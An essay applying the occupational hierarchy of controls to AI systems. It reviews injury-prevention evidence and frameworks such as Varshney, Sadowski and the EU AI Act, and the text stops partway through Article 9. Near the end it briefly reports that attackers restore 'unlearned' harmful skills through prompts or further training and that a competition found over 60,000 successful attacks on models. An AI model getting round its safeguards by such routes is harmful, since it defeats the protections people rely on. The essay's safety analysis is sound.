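# Applying the occupational safety hierarchy of controls to AI deployment

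## The hierarchy of controls and the reason for its order

The hierarchy of controls ranks the ways to protect people from a hazard, and safety professionals use it to decide what to try first. The first choice is to remove the hazard, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, placing a barrier between it and people, changing how people work and, last, giving them protective gear. The ranking was developed for dust, fumes and moving machinery. The reasons for this order determine whether it also suits newer hazards, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that can delete a company's database.

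*The Hierarchy of Controls*, an explainer in the trade magazine Safety+Health, illustrates the idea with an accident in which a hazardous substance splashes onto a chemical plant operator who is taking a sample. The injury is not serious. The investigators look into training, protective equipment and the details of the sampling station, and the article raises the question of whether anyone asked if the operator needed to take the sample at all.

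### Hazard, exposure, risk

*Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) basic standard for machine designers, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In the accident above, the hazard is the substance in the pipe, which remains a hazard even when nobody is near it. Exposure begins when a person comes into contact with the hazard or stands where contact could happen, as the operator does at the open valve.

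Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be, so a strong acid in a sealed pipe is a serious hazard but a small risk. WorkSafeBC, the workplace safety agency of British Columbia, counts exposure as a third factor, since the same liquid poses a greater risk to someone who samples it daily than to someone who samples it once a year.

A control is any measure that removes a hazard or reduces its risk (ISO's term is "risk reduction measure"). The risk that remains afterwards is the residual risk. ISO distinguishes the residual risk after a machine's designer has finished from the residual risk after its users have added their own measures. Neither is ever zero, because every product contains some hazard.

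### The five levels

The best-known version of the hierarchy comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, each of which can be applied to the sampling accident.

Elimination removes the hazard, so that no exposure can occur. At the sampling station, this means no longer taking the sample, which may be possible if nobody uses the result any more or if an instrument inside the pipe could supply the same reading. Dennis Hendershot, a consultant on chemical process safety whom Safety+Health interviewed, thinks people skip this step out of habit, because they assume the job must go on as before and ask only which safety procedures it needs. Whether ending the sampling counts as elimination depends on how broadly the hazard is defined, since the substance is still in the plant and a maintenance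 worker may still come into contact with it.

Substitution replaces the hazard with something less hazardous that does the same job. Hendershot suggests taking the sample at another point in the plant, where the material is less concentrated. NIOSH gives the example of printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones, and warns that a substitute's own risks must be compared with the old ones. For example, industry replaced petroleum naphtha, a flammable solvent, with carbon tetrachloride, and later learned that carbon tetrachloride was toxic. Some of its replacements then came under suspicion too, as the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress, recounted in *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985).

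Engineering controls leave the hazard in place and keep it away from people. The plant might install an enclosed sampling point that fills the bottle behind a shield. According to NIOSH, the best controls of this kind are part of the original equipment, block the hazard at its source, resist tampering, need little action from the user and do not make the job harder. The last condition is easy to overlook, but if a shield doubles the time it takes to draw a sample, somebody will eventually prop it open.

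Administrative controls change how people work but leave the liquid and the valve unchanged. The plant could write a procedure for opening the valve, train operators in it, put up a sign, or rotate the task so that each person does it less often.

Personal protective equipment (PPE) is what the worker wears, such as goggles, gloves and an apron. It protects only people who wear it correctly every time, and if it fails, nothing else keeps the liquid off the skin.

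### Why the order runs this way

The upper levels rank higher mainly because they keep working without anyone's attention. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls reduce exposure "without significant human interaction", according to NIOSH, while the two lower levels take continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that engineering controls work "day after day, hour after hour, without depending on human supervision". In comments on a proposed federal rule, NIOSH (1989) said that any control must minimise dependence on human intervention, because that makes it reliable.

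Suppose the plant takes a sample every four hours, or 2,190 a year. A shield is installed once and is in place for every sample. Goggles protect the operator only if they are put on each time, including at four in the morning and on the day the usual pair is missing. Even an operator who remembers 99 times in 100 would take about 22 samples a year without goggles. The choice a person has to make each time for a control to work is a decision-to-use, and controls that don't require one rank higher.

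*Hierarchy of Controls*, a training chart from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sorts the levels in nearly the same way. The top levels require a physical change to the workplace, administrative controls require a worker or employer to do something, and PPE requires workers to wear something.

For machines, ISO similarly puts safe design first because measures built into a machine are likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The wording has barely changed since an earlier edition (ISO, 2003). Instructions and warnings can also fail at several points. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) points out that people may not see or hear a warning, may not understand it, or may understand it and disregard it.

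Three secondary reasons also support this order. A control near the source leaves room for a backup further along. If the enclosed sampling point leaks, the operator may still be wearing goggles, but if goggles are the primary control, no later control remains when they fail. The Office of Technology Assessment added that employers and inspectors can measure whether a ventilation system works, but can hardly watch every worker put on every mask. A control at the source also protects bystanders, who would each need their own gear under a PPE policy.

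This argument rests on how controls work, and how far injury records support it is a separate question. The difference between levels is also one of degree, because upper-level controls can still depend on people. A ventilation system does nothing once its fan stops, so somebody has to service the fan. But that requires a maintenance crew to remember a task every few months, instead of every operator remembering a precaution at every sample.

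### Design, guard, warn

People who make products use a shorter version with three steps, which ISO calls inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for use. Laughery and Wogalter give the popular form, "design, guard and warn". EU law requires machinery manufacturers to follow this order. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, they must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then take protective measures against the risks they cannot eliminate, and then inform users of the residual risks.

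The list is shorter because a manufacturer controls less than an employer does. An employer can rotate staff, supervise them and discipline anyone who doesn't wear goggles. A manufacturer can design the machine and its guards, but beyond that can only give people information and hope they act on it. The steps correspond to the five levels as follows.

| NIOSH level | ISO step | Laughery and Wogalter |
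|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Inherently safe design | Design |
| Substitution | Inherently safe design | Design |
| Engineering controls | Mostly safeguarding | Mostly guard |
| Administrative controls | Information for use | Mostly warn |
| PPE | Information for use | Guard |

The categories do not match exactly. Limiting the force of a moving part would count as an engineering control in a factory, but ISO classes it as inherently safe design because it needs no guard. The classification of PPE varies more. ISO puts it in the last step because the designer can only describe the gear users should wear, while Laughery and Wogalter class gloves and goggles as physical guards. They also recognise "procedural guards", such as requiring a doctor's prescription before a patient can obtain a drug. NIOSH would probably class these as administrative controls, where it lists limits on access. These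 differences are about labels, and all the sources rank a change in the product above a message about it.

Reclining car seats show how all three steps can apply to one hazard. Most front seats sold in the United States recline until they are nearly flat, and in a moving car that takes the shoulder belt off the passenger's chest and makes the restraint useless. A manufacturer could design out the hazard by stopping the seat from reclining so far. It could guard against the hazard with an interlock, a device that blocks one action while another condition holds. The interlock would stop the car from driving while the seat is down, and stop the seat from going down while the engine is running. Or the manufacturer could print a warning in the owner's manual. According to Laughery and Wogalter, virtually all manufacturers chose the manual, although most people do not know about the hazard. The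 manufacturers believed that customers wanted the feature, and argued that a tired driver can pull over and sleep. The second reason is a fair objection to redesigning the seat, but an interlock would still let that driver park and lie back.

### Where warnings and training belong

In the five-level version, warnings and training normally count as administrative controls. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet for employers, divides that level into procedures, training and warnings. The warnings include signs, labels, alarms, instructions and computer messages. Other versions give warnings more prominence. The University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which follows the American national standard ANSI Z10, labels the fourth level "Warnings / Administrative", and some industrial hygienists list warnings as a separate element. Johnson's *The Hierarchy of Controls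 as a Risk Management Tool* (2024) describes the NIOSH pyramid as only one form of a flexible idea, but it still places warnings, procedures and PPE at the bottom as the options that depend on workers.

It makes sense to group warnings, training, rules and review steps as administrative controls, because all of them are meant to protect people by influencing what they do. But warnings and training work differently. A warning appears at or near the moment of use and has only seconds to take effect. Training happens beforehand and has to be remembered, though it can teach a skill that no label could convey. The dispute over how far messages to users can make AI safe is about these two measures in particular, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. Each therefore needs to be examined separately, and apart from rules and review steps.

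### From respirators to Prevention through Design

The idea behind the hierarchy is older than the pyramid diagram. The Office of Technology Assessment traced it through a series of American standards for protective equipment. The commentary to the 1938 standard called it "obviously better to remove the hazard" than to protect the worker against it, and recommended that granite cutters draw the dust away with an exhaust system before considering masks. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence. By 1969 the preference had moved from the commentary into the rule itself, which called for employers to prevent air contamination by engineering measures "as far as feasible", and to use respirators where those measures were not feasible or not yet ready. OSHA copied that paragraph word for word into its first regulations in 1971, which gave it the force of law.

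The dispute then centered on the word "feasible." In 1983 OSHA opened a review of the policy and received 132 comments. Employers wanted the freedom to choose respirators, while unions wanted the rule left unchanged. Cost explains much of the disagreement. For one group of industries, OSHA estimated that meeting its lead standard would cost nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million with respirators. The Office of Technology Assessment noticed that in such proceedings nearly every safety professional endorsed the hierarchy, and many then explained why it did not apply to their own industry. The policy survived, and in 1989 NIOSH congratulated OSHA for publicly reaffirming it.

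The next development concerned timing. In the early 1990s the safety engineer Fred Manuele studied investigation reports on workplace injuries and illnesses, more than 1,600 of them according to *From the NIOSH Director's desk*, a column in the trade magazine ISHN. Manuele (2008) recalled in *Prevention through Design (PtD)* that over 35% of the reports pointed to a flaw in the design of the workplace or the work method that the corrective actions did not address, as in the chemical splash example. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, set up an Institute for Safety through Design in 1995 and closed it as planned ten years later.

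NIOSH launched a national initiative called Prevention through Design at a workshop in Washington in July 2007. NIOSH's *The State of the National Initiative on Prevention through Design* (2014) defines the term as covering all efforts to anticipate hazards to workers and design them out, in buildings, tools, work methods, new technologies and the organisation of work. The case for this approach rests on cost as well as safety. Elimination and substitution are the hardest levels to fit into a process that is already running, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Bach's *Prevention Through Design* adds that where a hazard does not exist, nobody has to buy protective equipment for it, inspect the equipment, or train and supervise people in its use.

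### Two misreadings

The hierarchy sets the order in which to look for controls, and most real solutions combine several levels. Laughery and Wogalter give the example of a power station, where an owner who puts up a fence should still hang a danger sign on it. Controls at one level often depend on controls at another. An exhaust system is an engineering control, but it needs inspection, maintenance and trained operators, all of which OSHA counts as administrative controls. In *Hazard Prevention and Control*, OSHA advises employers to combine controls when no single one fully protects workers, and to use interim measures until better ones are in place. Under its rules for toxic substances in the 1980s, an employer whose ventilation could not bring exposure down to the legal limit still had to install it, and then issue respirators for the remainder. Ventilation helps even then, because respirators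 often fail and a worker whose mask leaks is better off in cleaner air.

The lower levels of the hierarchy are still useful. NIOSH states that administrative controls and PPE can be effective, and it requires PPE where other measures cannot bring exposure down to a safe level. Laughery and Wogalter rank warnings last of three, but they say that doubts about reliability are no reason to leave out a warning where one is appropriate. Some risk will remain after the higher-level controls are applied, so the lower-level ones will be needed in places. If the plant needs its sample and the weaker material elsewhere will not do, someone will have to stand at that valve, and that person should know what is in the pipe and wear goggles.

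The hierarchy does not specify when a lower-level control is good enough. *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, published by In Compliance for manufacturers, fairly criticizes it for offering no guidance on when a guard or a warning is acceptable in place of a redesign. OSHA's worksheet lists considerations such as cost, durability and the burden on workers, but leaves employers to weigh them. ISO, however, does not allow information for use to replace design or guards that the maker could have provided. In practice, companies tend to settle for lower-level controls without anyone arguing for them. *PPE and the Hierarchy of Controls* (2024), from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), describes companies that hand out protective gear as a stopgap because they need a quick answer, then never look for a better one.

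## Whether the order is right: evidence from workplaces and hospitals

Companies that hand out goggles as a stopgap may be making a mistake, or they may have found something cheap that works well enough. Which it is depends on whether the upper levels of the hierarchy really protect people better than the lower ones. The case for trying design before behaviour rests on four premises:

1. A control that needs a decision each time fails more often than one that needs none.
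2. A control built into the workplace or the product goes on working for years.
3. Its own failures and side effects cost less than the harm it prevents.
4. Such a control is available for the hazard in question.

All four have to hold in a given case. A shield that never slips is no use if it injures the operator, or if nobody knows how to build it. Studies of workplace injuries are mostly evidence about reliability and persistence. Hospitals are a harder test of side effects and availability, because the hazard there is often also the treatment.

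### What a hundred studies found

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest comparison. It is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes evidence reviews on social policy. From about 43,000 references, it included 100 studies, which tested 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials. Another 30 compared a group that received the measure with one that did not, before and after its introduction, and 54 tracked injuries at several points in time, often in a single group. The review rated 32% of the evaluations as high quality and 42% as low. Its search ended in July 2015. It covers only accidents, not the slow diseases caused by dust and fumes, which were among the hierarchy's original targets.

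Most of the results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of injury with and without the measure. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the odds were half as high with the measure. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data. If it includes 1, chance alone could explain the result.

| Measure | Follow-up | Type of study | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
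| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | One randomised trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Engineering controls that need no choice by the worker | Mixed | Randomised and controlled, pooled | 0.31 (0.24–0.42) |
| Teaching | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Skills training, box cutters | Up to 1 year | One controlled study | 0.91 (0.39–2.12) |
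| Skills training, drivers | 2 years | One controlled study | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Intensive counselling | 1 to 3 years | One randomised trial | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) |
| Combined programmes | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Combined programmes | Up to 1 year | One randomised trial | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) |

At first sight, the table supports the hierarchy. In the best engineering result, the odds of injury fell by about 70%, while teaching barely changed them. Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that strong evidence favours engineering controls over other approaches, and measures aimed at a whole group or organisation over those aimed at individuals. Programmes that combined several kinds of measure had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included an engineering control.

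The individual figures are less certain than that conclusion. The 0.28 comes from only two studies, one of a redesigned hospital container for used needles and one of a safer box cutter for young, inexperienced workers. Only one randomised trial of an engineering control counted injuries. Hospital wards received needles with a safety device, and the 28% drop in the odds of injury could easily be due to chance. Combined programmes also look less effective in the randomised trial of them than in studies with weaker designs. One of the clearer randomised results in the review came from educating farm families. Educators visited them, went through guidelines on which jobs suit children of which age, and followed up with more information. The odds of a child being hurt fell by almost half.

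There is hardly any evidence for the order of the lower levels. Dyreborg and colleagues treated training as a separate category and found only two studies of other administrative controls, too few to judge. Two of the successes they credited to engineering also involved things that people wear. Surgeons who wore two pairs of gloves had about a third of the odds of a breach in the barrier between themselves and the patient (0.33), and New York firefighters in a new protective uniform suffered fewer leg burns (0.36). NIOSH would class both as PPE, the lowest level, so whether these results support engineering controls or PPE depends on whose classification one uses.

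### When people have to choose

The review's evidence on decision-to-use comes largely from studies of hospital needles. In two studies, hospitals trained staff to use new safety devices and then removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell by 80% in one and by 51% in the other. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safety syringes and needle-free drips but left the old equipment within reach, and its injuries fell by 22%. One would expect this pattern if controls work less well when staff can choose whether to use them. However, the hospitals, devices and years all differed, and the hospitals were not randomly assigned to keep or remove the old equipment.

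Patient lifts show a similar pattern. One study followed two sites after they introduced mobile lifts and a policy against lifting by hand. At the medical centre, muscle and joint injuries did not change (a ratio of 1.01), and few staff in the study adopted the lifts. At the community hospital, these injuries fell by 44%. Dyreborg and colleagues suspect that even this drop reflects fewer reports rather than fewer injuries, because a new policy made each clinical unit pay for its own staff's injuries.

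The pooled figures add little evidence that engineering controls work better when staff don't have to choose to use them. Among the studies that tracked injuries over time, controls that work by themselves had an odds ratio of 0.58 (0.46–0.71), and those that staff must choose to use had 0.55 (0.30–1.01). The central estimates are practically the same and the automatic kind only has the narrower range, although Dyreborg and colleagues read this as a sign that it does better. Sorting controls into the two kinds is also a matter of judgement. The review lists the same study of ceiling lifts both among the controls that work independently of behaviour and as an example of equipment that workers must decide to use. The finding that this decision matters therefore rests mainly on the needle studies and on common sense about why they differ.

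One case in the review counts against the hierarchy's order. A metalworking site in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still went without it after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, a drop of 93%, and stayed low for ten years. This is a before-and-after record from one site, so other changes may have contributed. Still, goggles are a textbook example of a control that workers must decide to use each time, and here they did as well as almost any machine in the review. The employer had left workers very little choice, which suggests narrowing the first premise to say that controls fail when people are free to skip them. An employer can remove some of that freedom through supervision and the threat of dismissal.

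### Comparing like with like

Engineering controls usually target one hazard, and researchers then count the injuries from that hazard. Safety training often targets every kind of injury. About half of the 120 interventions in the review had "all types of injuries" as their outcome, and any single measure will seem to have little effect on that total. The needle container, for example, cut the odds of injuries from containers by 82%, but the odds of sharps injuries in general by only 15%. If the researchers had counted every injury in the hospital, including bad backs and falls, they might have found no effect.

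A fairer test sets design against instruction for the same hazard. The review contains four such pairs, though its authors do not draw them together:

- In the randomised needle trial, one arm received the safety needles (0.72) and another a one-hour presentation with discussion (0.45, with a range of 0.15–1.31). The talk came out ahead, but neither result is distinguishable from chance.
- In the box-cutter study, the safer cutter (0.51) did better than training (0.91), again with ranges too wide to settle anything.
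- Among house builders who used nail guns, injuries per hour of tool use fell by 43% over four years as safer triggers and training both spread. In every year the trigger accounted for more of the protection.
- In West Virginia, logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had far fewer injuries than the rest of the industry (0.27). A separate programme of training, site visits and financial incentives for loggers in the same state made no difference (1.00).

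Three of the four favour the physical change. The logging result is the most striking, although companies that buy expensive machinery may differ from their competitors in other ways. Broad targets alone do not explain the poor result for teaching, since two of the three studies behind the pooled figure of 0.90 dealt specifically with needlestick injuries.

The review's counting method makes training look less effective than it is. When new equipment comes with instruction in how to use it, Dyreborg and colleagues count the two as one intervention and classify it under the equipment, because the equipment would be pointless without the instruction. A nurse who has never been shown how a retractable needle works, for example, may well hurt herself with it. The hospitals that removed their old needles had trained their staff first, but the result was credited to engineering. The low scores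 for training therefore describe training on its own. Dyreborg and colleagues write that training "is not effective in the absence of other efforts", but that it still has an essential function in worker safety.

Newer evidence is probably too weak to prove or overturn the hierarchy. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), written by researchers at the policy institute RAND Europe, covers 53 reviews published since 2015. It assesses the quality of the evidence but does not calculate which measures work best. Most of the reviews that graded their primary studies rated them poor or middling, and only seven rated them mostly moderate to high. Many studies measured knowledge or attitudes but not whether fewer people were hurt. Several reviews warned that small or non-random samples tend to inflate effects, which may partly explain why engineering controls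 look better in Dyreborg and colleagues' controlled studies than in their randomised trial. Twelve of the 53 reviews dealt with education and training, but only four with technology and engineering.

### Whether built-in controls last

Persistence is the easiest of the four premises to take for granted, because a guard bolted to a machine is still there the next year. Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that engineering controls have a moderate effect at follow-ups of one to three years, but only limited evidence of a small effect beyond three years. The only long-term study with a comparison group is the one of logging machines.

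A rebuilt production line at a paper mill shows why such results are hard to interpret. Accidents fell by more than half after the rebuild (0.44), but the department had started with about six times as many accidents as the comparison department, and an exceptionally bad record tends to improve by itself. The mill presumably rebuilt the line because it was dangerous, which makes the effect of the rebuild hard to separate from that tendency.

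Workers may also use equipment less over time, even when it stays in place. In one hospital programme that combined lifting equipment with training and new procedures, back injuries fell while the programme was being introduced, but much less afterwards. The researchers attributed this to shrinking funds, a lack of storage space for the equipment, and having no one in charge of it. This does not show that the effects of training last longer. Dyreborg and colleagues note that the effects of behavioural programmes seem to disappear once the incentives stop, and few of the training studies ran long enough to show whether their effects lasted. It is plausible that built-in controls hold up better over time, and this advantage is clearest for controls that leave people no way to do the job as they did before.

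### What a block can cost

Hospitals have tried the software equivalent of a machine guard on doctors' prescriptions. Ordering systems can show a pop-up when two drugs interact dangerously, but doctors ignore most pop-ups, so some systems refuse the order. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, described a randomised trial of such a refusal that their team had published in 2010.

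The two drugs were warfarin, which thins the blood, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Under the existing policy, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who prescribed them together, and some clinicians went ahead anyway. The trial began in August 2006 and assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals either to this policy or to a near-absolute block. Blocked clinicians saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get around the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

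The block succeeded in changing clinicians' behaviour. Those who encountered it did not reorder the drug within the next ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the group without it. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

The team also checked every month for harm from the block itself, and found that it had disrupted treatment for four of the 52 patients for whom it fired. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, was not given it preventively when that was appropriate. Two others received their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The university's ethics board then ended the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that withholding it from the control group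 seemed wrong.

None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, and a check of their records found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more harm than good, because nobody had checked the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. The trial measured prescriptions and delays, but not the injuries that would decide the question. It does show that a sensible built-in control can cause problems that a committee of experts fails to foresee.

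The block had side effects because some patients need both drugs, or urgently need one while still taking the other, and a rule that checks only the two drug names cannot distinguish these patients from the rest. Devices that prevent needlesticks avoid this problem because nobody needs to be pricked by a used needle. The designers of the block knew that some patients would need the combination and left two ways around it, but both returned the decision to a person, and 43% of the blocked orders were placed again within ten minutes. A tighter block would have prevented more of the dangerous combinations but also delayed more of the necessary ones.

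Other upper-level controls have also had drawbacks. Industry replaced flammable naphtha with carbon tetrachloride, which is toxic. Dyreborg and colleagues count "supermax" prisons as an engineering control because they protect prison officers by isolating violent inmates. This control places a burden on inmates for the sake of officers, but the results for officers' safety were mixed, and the researchers who studied it thought the evidence was too weak to justify such a drastic step.

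Weighing such drawbacks requires a rule for when a risk is low enough. Sujan et al. (2018), in *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction*, point out that companies in UK industries must reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable and justify their decisions to regulators in those terms. Health care has no such framework. The hierarchy can't serve as one because it doesn't measure the value of what a control interferes with.

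### When nothing can be built in

The hierarchy is of little use where no controls are available at its upper levels. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, followed teams at four British hospitals that had learned to look for hazards before anyone was hurt. Two teams worked on medication errors, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. Together they planned 42 controls. When the researchers sorted these by the NIOSH levels, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls, one was a substitution (replacing three kinds of pump with a single standard model) and none was an elimination.

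Liberati and colleagues acknowledge that hospital staff may be bad at thinking of strong controls, but they also doubt that the ranking suits hospitals, for three reasons. First, a label such as "training" covers everything from a lecture to a full simulation of an emergency, and the hierarchy ranks them all equally low. Second, the ranking ignores whether a control fits its hazard. If patients are at risk because staff do not know a procedure, teaching it may do more than new equipment. Third, the ranking ignores what helps staff adopt a control, such as support from management and respected colleagues. They would rather sort controls into kinds without ranking them and choose according to the setting, with strict standards where care is predictable and close monitoring and quick adaptation where it is not.

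These criticisms are fair, but they support training less than they may seem to. Quality and support matter just as much for engineering controls, as the unused patient lifts show. The study also did not measure whether any of the 42 controls worked, so it cannot show that the 35 administrative ones deserved a higher rating. The argument about fit is a stronger objection to the hierarchy, because when a hazard comes from missing knowledge, a lower-level control addresses the cause more directly than a higher-level one. Even so, Liberati and colleagues see some use for the hierarchy as a brainstorming prompt, and cite a structured method of this kind that led people to think of more, and more varied, controls.

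Safety professionals seem to share the hospital teams' habits. Van Kampen, Lammers and colleagues (2023), in *What works in safety*, surveyed members of the Dutch professional body for safety practitioners and asked which three measures had most improved safety at their companies. Of the respondents, 56% chose training for employees, 35% chose training for leaders, and only 1% chose designing computer systems around their users to reduce error. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the hierarchy.

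Practitioners may see benefits that injury statistics miss, but only about 12% of the members replied, and they judged by impression. They could choose only among measures their own company used, which favours common ones like training. When van Kampen and colleagues asked why companies adopt a measure, legal requirements and the example of other organisations ranked high. The survey is better evidence of what companies find easy to do than of what protects people. It still suggests that the fourth premise often fails in practice, either because no built-in control exists or because nobody has looked for one. Dyreborg and colleagues found the same gap in research, with no studies of engineering controls in construction, one of the most dangerous industries.

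### A good default and a poor law

The evidence is strong enough to justify starting at the top of the hierarchy and asking anyone who stops lower down to explain why. Physical changes usually work better than instruction against the same hazard, and the earlier reviews of engineering controls that Dyreborg and colleagues checked agreed with their own review. The explanation for this difference is also simple and does not depend on any one study. For a hazard that nobody has a use for, like the point of a used needle, that is enough reason to act without waiting for a trial.

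A control's higher level in the hierarchy is not enough to predict that it will work better than a particular lower one. Patient lifts have no effect if staff don't use them, and goggles were very effective when workers could be dismissed for not wearing them. The level also doesn't show whether a control will interfere with something people need. Where it might, it is sensible to try the control on a small scale first and count both the harm it causes and the harm it prevents. The Philadelphia team counted the harm caused, but not the harm prevented, before the software was used more widely, which is more than most hospitals do with a new alert.

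## What changes when the hazard is an AI system

Several writers have applied the hierarchy, or something close to it, to AI and to software in general. Their versions differ mainly in what they treat as the hazard. In the chemical plant, the hazard was the liquid in the pipe. With an AI system, it could be an error the model learned from its data, a machine the model steers, a dangerous skill, or the access people have given the system. Each of these hazards leads to different controls.

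### Where the hazard lies

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, located the hazard in what a model learns. A model can pick up quirks of its training data and then fail on cases that lack them. This matters most where errors do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or prison sentencing. Varshney took four general strategies from safety engineering and found a counterpart for each:

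- Inherently safe design keeps the hazard out of the system, as when a builder fills an airship with something other than hydrogen. For a model, this means making it simple enough for people to inspect, or leaving out data that has no causal link to the outcome, even if accuracy suffers a little.
- Safety reserves are spare capacity, like a beam that can bear more than its expected load. Let R(h, θ) be the expected harm from model h under conditions θ, and R*(θ) the lowest that any model could achieve there. The designer picks the model that keeps the largest value of R(h, θ)/R*(θ) as small as possible, which guards against the worst conditions instead of the average ones.
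- Safe fail means that a breakdown does no harm, as with an electrical fuse. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

Varshney does not rank the four strategies, and safe fail would be hard to rank because it is built into the system but leaves the final decision to a person. Safe fail also works only when the model's confidence score is reliable. The score is unreliable for cases unlike anything in the training data, so Varshney recommends sending every rare combination of features to a person.

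Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, starts from the workplace. The article, which NIOSH funded, proposes five principles for safety professionals:

1. "Trained algorithm", meaning software that gets its behaviour from training data, is a more useful term than "AI".
2. The algorithm is distinct from the machine it runs on.
3. An algorithm has no physical substance, so it cannot create a new physical, chemical or biological hazard. It can change the risk from an existing one, and it can directly create psychosocial hazards.
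4. The usual ways of measuring exposure still work, though knowledge of the algorithm improves them.
5. Employers can apply some controls themselves, while others are open only to the software's developer.

A self-driving forklift can hit people whether it follows fixed rules or a trained algorithm. Using a trained algorithm changes how likely a collision is and when it happens, so the forklift needs different controls. A safety officer can still study the risk through incident reports and compensation claims. It also helps to know how an AI system was trained, since a ventilation system trained in dry California may malfunction in humid Florida.

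Psychosocial hazards come from the way work is organised and cause stress and stress-related illness. Workers may have to keep up with an algorithm's pace, worry about how camera footage of them is used, or fear a collision even if none ever happens. A chatbot that assigns tasks has no moving parts, but it can cause as much stress as a bad manager. It can also send someone to repair a dangerous machine with the wrong instructions.

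Sadowski's framework is about harm to workers, so it has no obvious place for an agent that deletes a company's database. Wayne's *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)* describes a similar accident caused by a person. As a junior developer, Wayne had two command windows open, one for a local system and one for the company's live system, typed into the wrong one, and destroyed the live database. Wayne suggests that the hazard was a command window with unrestricted privileges. The company could have given junior staff a window that shows only a copy of the data. It could also have made a rule against junior staff connecting to the live system, which is an administrative control, or withheld their access keys, an engineering control that enforces the same rule.

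Wayne thinks software is unusually well suited to engineering controls. Software can do harm only through abilities that somebody gave it, whereas anyone can put a hand into a hydraulic press unless somebody adds a guard. Changing those abilities is also usually cheaper than rebuilding a machine.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) looks for hazards in the whole system, including the AI, its operators and the institutions around them. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged. US accident investigators found that the car's automation could not identify the crossing truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision model would have fixed only the first fault.

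It makes sense to define the hazard of an AI agent by both what it can do and who can influence it. An agent that can make payments is much more hazardous if it reads email from strangers than if only its owner can give it instructions.

### Data, model, system, ecosystem

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, come closest to ranking controls for AI. They start from the three steps of design, guards and information, and arrange measures for the most capable general-purpose models by where each one acts. Measures on the training data come first, then those on the model, the system around it, and the wider ecosystem of companies, users and governments. The researchers try to make the order reflect relative effectiveness, but also explain why none of the levels is dependable yet.

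At the data level, developers can filter out dangerous material before training. This may work better for complex knowledge, such as advanced science, than for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. At the model level, they can make a model "unlearn" a harmful skill, but attackers can easily restore it through prompts or further training. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. At the system level, monitoring reduces risk only if somebody acts on the alert in time. At the ecosystem level, documentation and incident reports do not reduce risk directly.

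Another problem with applying this order to deployed agents is that it ranks controls by their distance from the model, while the original hierarchy ranks them by their distance from the hazard. Training a model to refuse suspicious payments acts on the model itself, and will sometimes fail. Cutting off its access to the bank account eliminates that hazard without changing the data or the model. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between instructions, which make an agent less likely to break a rule, and access control, which removes entire categories of action.

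### The order in EU law

The EU's AI Act contains a version of the hierarchy for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. To achieve this, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must:

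1. eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible";
2. where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

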